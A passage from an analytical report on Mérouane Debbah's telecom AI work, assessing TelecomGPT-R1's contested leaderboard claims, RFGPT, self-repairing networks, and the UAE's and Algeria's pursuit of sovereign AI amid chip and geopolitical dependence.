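| TeleLogs | Diagnose faults | 52.4 | 64.8 | 99.0 | 96.3 | 82.0 |
| TeleMath | Telecom mathematics | 29.8 | 77.4 | 82.4 | 87.4 | 73.0 |
| TeleQnA | General telecom knowledge | 81.3 | 85.4 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 85.2 |
| TeleTables | Tables in 3GPP standards | 84.9 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 61.8 | 48.0 |
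| Mean of seven | | 64.2 | 80.5 | 89.6 | 86.0 | 75.6 |
| Mean of six | | 60.7 | 78.9 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 80.2 |

The worked examples raised the 27-billion-parameter model's mean from 64.2% to 80.5%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 89.6%. More than half of the gain from reinforcement learning came from TeleLogs. Part of the gain from the worked examples may have little to do with telecom knowledge. The Qwen base scored 29.8% on TeleMath, well below the 45.5% of Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from an older generation. It may have lost marks because of how it formatted its answers or because it reached the team's limit of 8,192 tokens per response.

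Post-training mattered more than size. After both stages, the 4-billion-parameter version averaged 79.8%, far above the 27-billion-parameter base model without post-training. The mixture of questions also mattered, because training on only one of the four kinds of work did little to improve results on the others and sometimes worsened them.

### The claim to first place

Khalifa University (2026) announced on 25 June that TelecomGPT-R1 had the highest score on the leaderboard. Debbah said in the announcement that "open telecom AI can lead, not only participate". But the lead over AT&T's model depends entirely on the TeleTables test, and the team gave its own models an easier version of it.

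In *TeleTables*, Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues (2026) at Huawei tested models in two ways. In the first, a model sees only a table's number and the document's title, and has to answer from memory. No general model scored above 41%. In the second, the prompt includes the table, and the best models scored above 90%. Wang and colleagues call their setting "TeleTables-Easy", and according to a footnote in the model card, they put the table in the prompt. But the scores they list for rival models look like the results of answering from memory. For instance, they list 30.0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, but Ezzakri and colleagues measured 91.4% when it could see the table, which is higher than TelecomGPT-R1-27B's 88.0%.

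Without TeleTables, TelecomGPT-R1-27B averages 89.9% and AT&T's model 90.0%, effectively a tie, though AT&T's model has less than a third as many parameters. The model card describes the two as "on par" in one passage but claims a lead in another.

The lead over general models is smaller than the team reported. It is 9.8 points over Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general model, rather than 14.0. GSMA's scores for general models are also imprecise. The *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset* shows that several scores come from samples of 100 questions, with a standard error of about five points. Averaging over six tests reduces the error to about two points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

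The comparison is also out of date, because Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the general models in it with stronger ones. Specialised models may still be ahead. Pearce (2026), in *Telcos step up to the AI model challenge*, reported in September that GSMA's Naresh Chouhan still considered the leading general models weak in telecom settings. But TelecomGPT-R1 lost first place to OTel 2.0, which AT&T released in July. OTel 2.0 is a version of Google's Gemma 4 trained further on 400 billion tokens of telecom text. Powell, in *AT&T's OTel 2.0 is now live*, reported that it topped the leaderboard and that the top three models were all adapted to telecoms.

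Debbah also helped write the papers behind three of the seven tests: TeleQnA, TeleMath and TeleLogs. This is common in a small field, and the questions are public. But some of the training material closely resembles the tests. Many training questions, like those in the 3GPP-TSG test, ask which working group a text belongs to. The team removed only training items that exactly matched a test item. More than half of the six-test lead over Gemini comes from 3GPP-TSG and TeleLogs, where practice on the same kind of question would help most.

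### "Built from the ground up"

Wang and colleagues made TelecomGPT-R1 by adapting a general-purpose system, Qwen, and the files in KU Research Institute for Digital Future's *TelecomGPT-R1* repository still carry the label "qwen3_5". The university was therefore wrong to announce the model as "built from the ground up" for the telecom industry and to contrast it with adapted general-purpose systems. The team did build the training questions, the solutions and the rewards. The model's dependence on Qwen also matters for the question of national control.

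The repository provides TelecomGPT-R1's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, and the team has promised the code and training recipe. The list of releases doesn't include the training examples, so the model is best described as open-weight. It runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, so an operator could keep it on its own premises and train it further on confidential network records.

The TeleTables results suggest that such a domain-specific model is worth having when it must answer from memory. Ezzakri and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model with extra training on 3GPP documents. It scored 58.0% from memory, better than every general model in the study. When the tables were in the prompt, it scored 65.0%, against 92.6% for the best general model. Specialised training supplied missing facts but didn't make up for weaker reasoning. An operator with a good search system could give a strong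 general model the right document each time, which weakens the case for a separate telecom model. But search is not yet a full substitute, because although tools built for telecom standards have raised accuracy by up to 18%, questions about standards remain the hardest kind.

### RFGPT

RFGPT is harder to replace with a general chatbot because it works on radio signals. A receiver records a signal as a rapid series of number pairs. Software cuts the recording into short windows and calculates how much energy the signal has at each frequency in each window. This produces a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis and frequency on the other. An encoder turns the picture into tokens, which a language model processes with the user's question.

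According to Khalifa University, the model can identify the type of transmission, detect overlapping signals, count the users of a Wi-Fi network and extract information from 5G signals. Much of this could help an engineer find interference. It is less certain how well such a model works on real signals if it was trained on simulated ones. The institute has built a separate platform, RF-Analyzer, to test that.

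GSMA included RFGPT among the open-weight models in its Open Telco AI programme. In November 2026 the newspaper Al-Ittihad reported that the university, GSMA and the chipmaker AMD were offering it to operators for evaluation, in an initiative launched at the industry's congress in Doha. Operators can try the model on their own problems, but the offer does not yet show that it works in their networks.

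### Networks that repair themselves

Debbah's larger aim is a network that finds and repairs its own faults without human intervention. TelecomGPT-R1 scored 99.0% on TeleLogs, but TeleLogs tests only part of what such a network would have to do. Every question starts from a known fault and offers a fixed list of causes, while a real network also produces false alarms, faults with several causes and faults that nobody has seen before. After diagnosing a fault, the system must also choose a repair, carry it out without disturbing neighbouring cells, and check that it worked. Even if the 99% held up in practice, the system would act on about 100 wrong diagnoses in every 10,000.

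Debbah's own team has been cautious about this. In the earlier 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues wrote that the use of language models in telecoms "remains far from day-to-day deployment". In *GSMA Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks ranks frontier AI models for Telco AI*, Powell also found a critical gap in readiness for network automation and recommended hybrid systems. GSMA now offers simulated networks, including a complete 5G system, in which an agent has to configure equipment and fix problems. Good results on these tasks would be much stronger evidence for Debbah's aim than a slightly higher leaderboard score.

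The Digital Future Institute describes three safeguards for its models in general: monitoring, regression tests to catch updates that break something, and controlled rollout. It sets out stricter controls for an energy-management demo, where people stay involved, access depends on role, the system keeps audit logs, and recommending an action is strictly separate from carrying it out. An operator could apply the same separation to network faults by first comparing the model's recommendations with engineers' decisions, then allowing automatic repairs only where a mistake is easy to reverse. Changing an antenna's tilt can leave a street without coverage, so even a simple repair would need a tested way to undo it.

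## Sovereign AI in the Gulf, 2025 to 2026

A telecom operator that lets a model run part of its network depends on whoever controls the model, so Debbah's work in the field leads directly to his case for sovereign AI. He makes that case most fully in *From TelecomGPT to sovereign AI*, an interview the Lebanese newspaper Annahar published on 26 December 2025.

### What Debbah means by control

Debbah defines sovereignty as end-to-end control of the AI stack, "from data and training to deployment and governance", and says it is not isolation. In Annahar's paraphrase, this means in practice that a country trains its models on local data from the field where it will use them, hosts them on national infrastructure, makes them transparent enough to audit, and fits them to its own laws and culture.

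The definition leaves open how much foreign supply is compatible with control. Brookings (2026) argues that no country can separate itself entirely from the research, supply chains and data behind AI, and that governments must manage these dependencies. Debbah could accept that, since he rejects isolation, but end-to-end control is a far more ambitious goal than managed dependence. One way to tell the two apart is to ask, for each layer, whether the system would keep running if the foreign supplier withdrew, and whether the country could build its successor.

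Debbah's list omits chips, the layer where the Gulf would find those questions hardest to answer. Others leave them out too. Talal Al Kaissi, an executive at the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, described sovereignty to GZERO Media (2026) as a practical matter of controlling data and deployment. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a summit in Dubai that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence, as Caulfield reports in *NVIDIA CEO*. A country that follows Huang's advice may own its data and models, but it will probably buy its hardware from Nvidia.

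### The UAE's programme in late 2026

The UAE has three families of national models. TII makes Falcon, G42 and its partners make Jais, and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence makes K2 Horizon. K2 Horizon comes closest to meeting Debbah's requirement of auditability, because its makers published the training data and code.

Data centres take far more money. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such project outside the United States, with G42 leading the consortium under a new agreement between the two governments. The first large piece is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster. According to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), G42 builds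 the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, and Cisco provides security and networking. At an assumed two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the cluster's first 200 megawatts would power about 100,000 chips, compared with the 4,096 used in the largest Falcon training run.

That first phase seems to be late. Kamel reported in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) that builders were aiming to finish it in that quarter. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still listed the 200 megawatts as due before the end of the year, though the article is weak evidence of a missed deadline.

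The war with Iran has changed the plan for the rest. The Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah reported in early September that state-backed companies had kept building after taking steps to protect workers at the height of the fighting. A few days later, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, cited six people who said that the UAE was quietly revising the 5-gigawatt project. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, describes a network of smaller, hardened sites in place of a single ten-square-mile campus, which Iran had named as a target. A government can copy a model's weights to a second country in an afternoon, but it can't do that with a data centre. National hosting may make servers safer from foreign courts, but it also keeps them within range of a neighbour's missiles, a risk that Debbah's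 definition leaves out.

Electricity is the part of the stack that the UAE controls most securely. G42 plans to use nuclear, solar and gas power, according to Maccioni. But Zanon reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. For a 5-gigawatt campus, that implies national demand of about 20 gigawatts.

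The UAE has least control over its chip supply, because it depends on American companies for the chips and needs US government permission to import them. Maccioni says the UAE uses its good relations with Washington to secure access. *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch*, a promotional article by UAE Preferred, says the US government has approved exports of advanced chips to G42 and that the data centre's capacity is dedicated to American companies. If it is right about the capacity, Stargate UAE is largely an American computing centre on Emirati land. The centre can still bring the country income and influence, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents AI services as a possible export business.

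Benaich (2025), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is political branding*, argues that Stargate UAE relies entirely on American chips, software and infrastructure, and calls the result closer to digital colonialism. He is right about the dependence, but "colonialism" poorly describes a relationship in which Abu Dhabi also buys American infrastructure. Rahman (2026), in *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*, reports that a group including BlackRock and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, completed its purchase of Aligned Data Centers, an American firm valued at $40 billion, in July 2026. The purchase gives both sides a reason to stay on good terms. But Aligned's American data centres are under American law, so Abu Dhabi gained influence rather than sovereign control.

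Saudi Arabia is making a similar bet. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that Humain, a company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from local and foreign investors. It notes that projects in both countries depend on international partners, including OpenAI. Europe has the same trouble with chips, and *‘Getting control where we can’* (Gerut, 2026) describes a more modest aim there. That phrase fits the Gulf's position better than "end-to-end control" does.

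A very small group of Emiratis firmly controls AI governance in the UAE. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser, controls G42, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. He also chairs the council responsible for Abu Dhabi's AI policy. A useful audit needs an auditor independent of the system's owner, which is hard to arrange when one person has authority over both the policy and the largest company.

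### Falcon and TelecomGPT-R1, layer by layer

Falcon and TelecomGPT-R1 depend on foreign suppliers in different places. The last column takes up the question of withdrawal.

| Layer | Falcon-180B | TelecomGPT-R1 | If foreign suppliers withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | American (Nvidia A100) | American (Nvidia H200) | Installed chips would keep working, but replacements would be hard to get |
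| Cloud | Amazon, for training | Eight chips, few enough for one server | A new Falcon-sized run would need another cluster |
| Base model | TII's own | Alibaba's Qwen3.5 | Existing copies would still run |
| Data | Mostly English web pages | Public telecom documents, with solutions by other AI models | Both teams could reuse what they had stored |
| Hosting | Anyone with eight 80-gigabyte chips | Anyone with one | Local copies would still run |
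| Governance | TII's own licence, part of the data public | Apache 2.0 licence, Qwen's training data not public | Local owners could still set their own rules |

Falcon has the stronger claim to sovereignty over its base model, since TII chose the data and design and trained the model from scratch. TII's chief executive, Ray O. Johnson, goes further in Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond*, saying that Abu Dhabi's AI research aims to be "sovereign by design". But TII trained the 2023 models on Amazon's cloud, so their computing was not sovereign. Falcon-180B also didn't meet Debbah's requirement of local data, because its training text was mostly English.

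TelecomGPT-R1 is easier to host, since it needs only one chip, which a small operator could afford. Its training data is specific to telecoms but not to the Gulf. An Annahar interview describes TelecomGPT as trained on private, multilingual data that includes Arabic, but the interview came out six months before TelecomGPT-R1, which was trained on material from public sources.

TelecomGPT-R1 falls short of Debbah's standard for auditability. An operator can test the model's answers and inspect its weights, but can't check what Alibaba trained Qwen on or see the university's own training examples. An auditor may be able to show that the model repeatedly gives a wrong diagnosis without being able to find out why.

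### How long a downloaded model lasts

The strongest reply to the charge of dependence is that Alibaba can't take back the copies of Qwen3.5 that Debbah's team used. This is a good reply for a model already in service, because an operator with the files and a suitable chip could keep TelecomGPT-R1 running through a trade war or a change of policy in Beijing.

The reply is weaker for the next model. The operator could add new 3GPP standards by further training, but the team's best route to stronger reasoning is a stronger base model, and for that it relies on what developers such as Alibaba, which makes Qwen, choose to release. In November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it says rivals the best American models, without releasing the weights (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026). Alibaba had kept earlier Max models closed too, so this doesn't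 show that it has given up on open weights, and it may still release smaller Qwen4 models.

Debbah's team could change its base-model supplier fairly easily. Its post-training used only eight chips, and it could repeat the process on Google's Gemma, Falcon or K2 Horizon. K2 Horizon would give the team an Emirati base model with training data open to inspection. The scores might drop, and the team would have to run the training to find out. The team still depends on somebody publishing a strong open-weight model, though not on Alibaba in particular.

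American policy complicates the choice. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused Alibaba and five other Chinese companies of copying American models through "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. One US official called it the main reason Chinese models had caught up, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one of several factors.

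The accusation does not itself ban the models, but Washington also decides which chips the UAE can import, so it could make new shipments conditional on dropping models from the accused companies. The operator would still have the weights but might no longer be free to use them. TelecomGPT-R1 depends on both American and Chinese technology, so a dispute between the two countries could hurt it even if neither had any complaint against the UAE.

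### Why Falcon and Jais have few users

Falcon and Jais have been adopted far less widely than ChatGPT or Gemini. Debbah told Annahar that the reasons are mainly structural rather than technical, citing inertia, a shortage of developer tools, and a lingering bias towards global brands. The obvious alternative explanation is that the regional models perform worse.

Usage data can't settle the matter because there seems to be no public count of Falcon or Jais users to compare with the figures that OpenAI and Google publish. Download counts are a poor substitute, since an automated system may fetch the same file hundreds of times and a ministry can serve its whole staff from one copy.

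Performance comparisons are more informative, and most of them count against Debbah's explanation. Falcon-180B trailed GPT-4 in 2023, and Falcon-H1R trailed an Alibaba model of similar size in 2026. Falcon-Emirati led other open models on Emirati dialect and culture, but that doesn't show how it compares with ChatGPT or Gemini.

Falcon's early success is also evidence against a strong bias towards famous brands. In 2023 TII was little known outside the Gulf, but developers noticed Falcon because it led the open models of the time. Debbah's team then chose Qwen as the base for TelecomGPT-R1. He had helped lead the Falcon project, so he would have known Falcon was an option. Qwen's better tools may have influenced the choice, which would support part of his explanation, but its performance probably did too.

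TII created some of the structural barriers itself. It initially set a fee for Falcon-40B, and it released Falcon-180B under a restrictive licence, though that model was in any case too large for most small developers to run.

Debbah's account is more convincing for ordinary users, who rarely read benchmark tables and use what is already on their phones. The Stargate agreement may strengthen this habit. According to the IEEE ComSoc blog, OpenAI said the agreement would include free access to an enhanced ChatGPT across the UAE. Annahar's own introduction to Debbah mentions that he was on a list generated by Gemini of five Arab figures who shaped technology in 2025.

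Gemini may also have an advantage in cultural alignment, where regional models should be strongest. A UAE index named it the most culturally aligned AI, according to a headline published alongside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. The significance of that result depends on which models the index covered and who wrote the questions. If it holds up, developers of regional models can't rely on cultural alignment alone to win users.

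Debbah sees better prospects in telecoms, defence and health care, where he says trust and explainability increasingly outweigh performance. This is plausible because a hospital may rule out any service that sends patient records abroad, however good it is. He named no customers and gave no figures in the interview. He said his teams at Khalifa University are now turning research models into products that customers can install easily, which would address the shortage of tools.

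### Advising Algeria, Kazakhstan and the UAE

Debbah has also advised governments, most prominently in Algeria. He headed the National Scientific Council for Artificial Intelligence, which the government formed in 2023 to recommend policy, according to Middle East AI News' *AI stakeholders convene to advance Algeria's national strategy*. In December 2024 the council presented a national strategy whose six pillars are research, skills, infrastructure, support for the AI sector, regulation and a set of priority industries. Debbah said the strategy was meant to keep pace with technological change, and Ecofin Agency's *Algeria Unveils AI Strategy to Boost Digital Transformation* (2024) lists reducing reliance on imported technology among its aims.

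The council had adopted only a draft of the strategy, as Digital Policy Alert's *Algerian National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* records, though some accounts treat that launch as formal adoption. Algeria (2025) told a United Nations panel in November 2025 that the strategy was still "in the process of adoption". According to Algerian Radio's *Government Meeting* (2026), the cabinet reviewed the draft again on 25 May 2026, and the Council of Ministers had yet to approve it. Implementation began on 5 August, when the higher education minister chaired a first coordination meeting.

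Algeria's plans are close to Debbah's definition of sovereignty. Saada (2026), in *Kamel Baddari Launches Implementation of Algeria’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, lists open, sovereign models for the state's own needs, more national computing centres, and protected national storage for government data. Debbah led an advisory council, but the public documents don't show which proposals were his.

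Algeria is much further from carrying out such a plan than Abu Dhabi. Its UN submission describes the country's computing infrastructure as still under consolidation and its data as limited and fragmented. The submission suggests training existing models, such as Meta's Llama 2, further on local data. Debbah now recommends the same approach for Arabic, and both proposals rely on a foreign base model. Algeria's main strength is talent. Middle East AI News counted 57,702 computer science students, and 74 master's programmes in AI across 52 universities. Start-ups also get some help from abroad, including at pilot sites that AlgeriaTech says are run with Huawei, Debbah's former employer.

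His role in Kazakhstan is less visible. In January 2025 he joined a discussion in Abu Dhabi with President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, who was setting up an international council on AI. The Kazakh president's *The Head of State held a meeting with experts* (2025) lists Debbah and his former TII colleague Almazrouei among the participants, but reports only what Tokayev said. Debbah later became a member of the council, an advisory body that Tokayev created by decree, according to Caspian Post's *President Tokayev Launches AI Council to Drive Kazakhstan’s Tech-Fueled Future*. At its first meeting, on 1 October 2025, Tokayev called AI essential to the country's sovereignty, according to *President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev held the first meeting of the Council* (2025).

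In the UAE, Debbah's policy work concerns 6G. His research centre and the national telecoms regulator published a strategic vision for it in 2024, and since 2025 he has led the research and development group of the national 6G committee. His institute also develops telecom models with du, an operator that the same regulator oversees. This work gives him practical knowledge of the subject and his institute an interest in how the country plans its networks.

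### Risk and regulation

Debbah has published very little on AI risk, safety or regulation in Arabic, French or English. His clearest statement is *Commentary on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Debbah, 2023), a few paragraphs that TII issued when he was its senior scientific AI adviser. He supported the European Union's approach, including special limits in sensitive areas such as health care and heavier penalties for riskier uses. He put the safety of the public and its data first, and asked how governments could protect consumers without holding back innovation.

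He also praised the law's emphasis on transparency and wrote that "open-source models are the best way to achieve this". The argument suited his employer, TII, whose main AI product was then a family of downloadable models. It holds only if developers release the data and code along with the weights, and he didn't address misuse in the comment.

Two years later, in the Annahar interview, he listed governance, along with memory and coordination between fields, among the problems developers must solve before people can hand tasks to AI agents on a large scale. He didn't propose specific rules. He also doesn't appear to have taken a public position on whether developers should withhold the weights of very capable models, or on the danger that people could lose control of advanced AI.

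Debbah's definition of sovereignty requires AI systems that a country can audit, but he told Annahar that he also wants AI agents in masts and routers to retrain themselves in real time. This makes the governance problem harder, because an auditor who approves a model can't vouch for the version that exists after it retrains. The regression tests and controlled rollout that his institute describes would help, but they would also slow the network's adaptation, and Debbah has not said how much delay he would accept.
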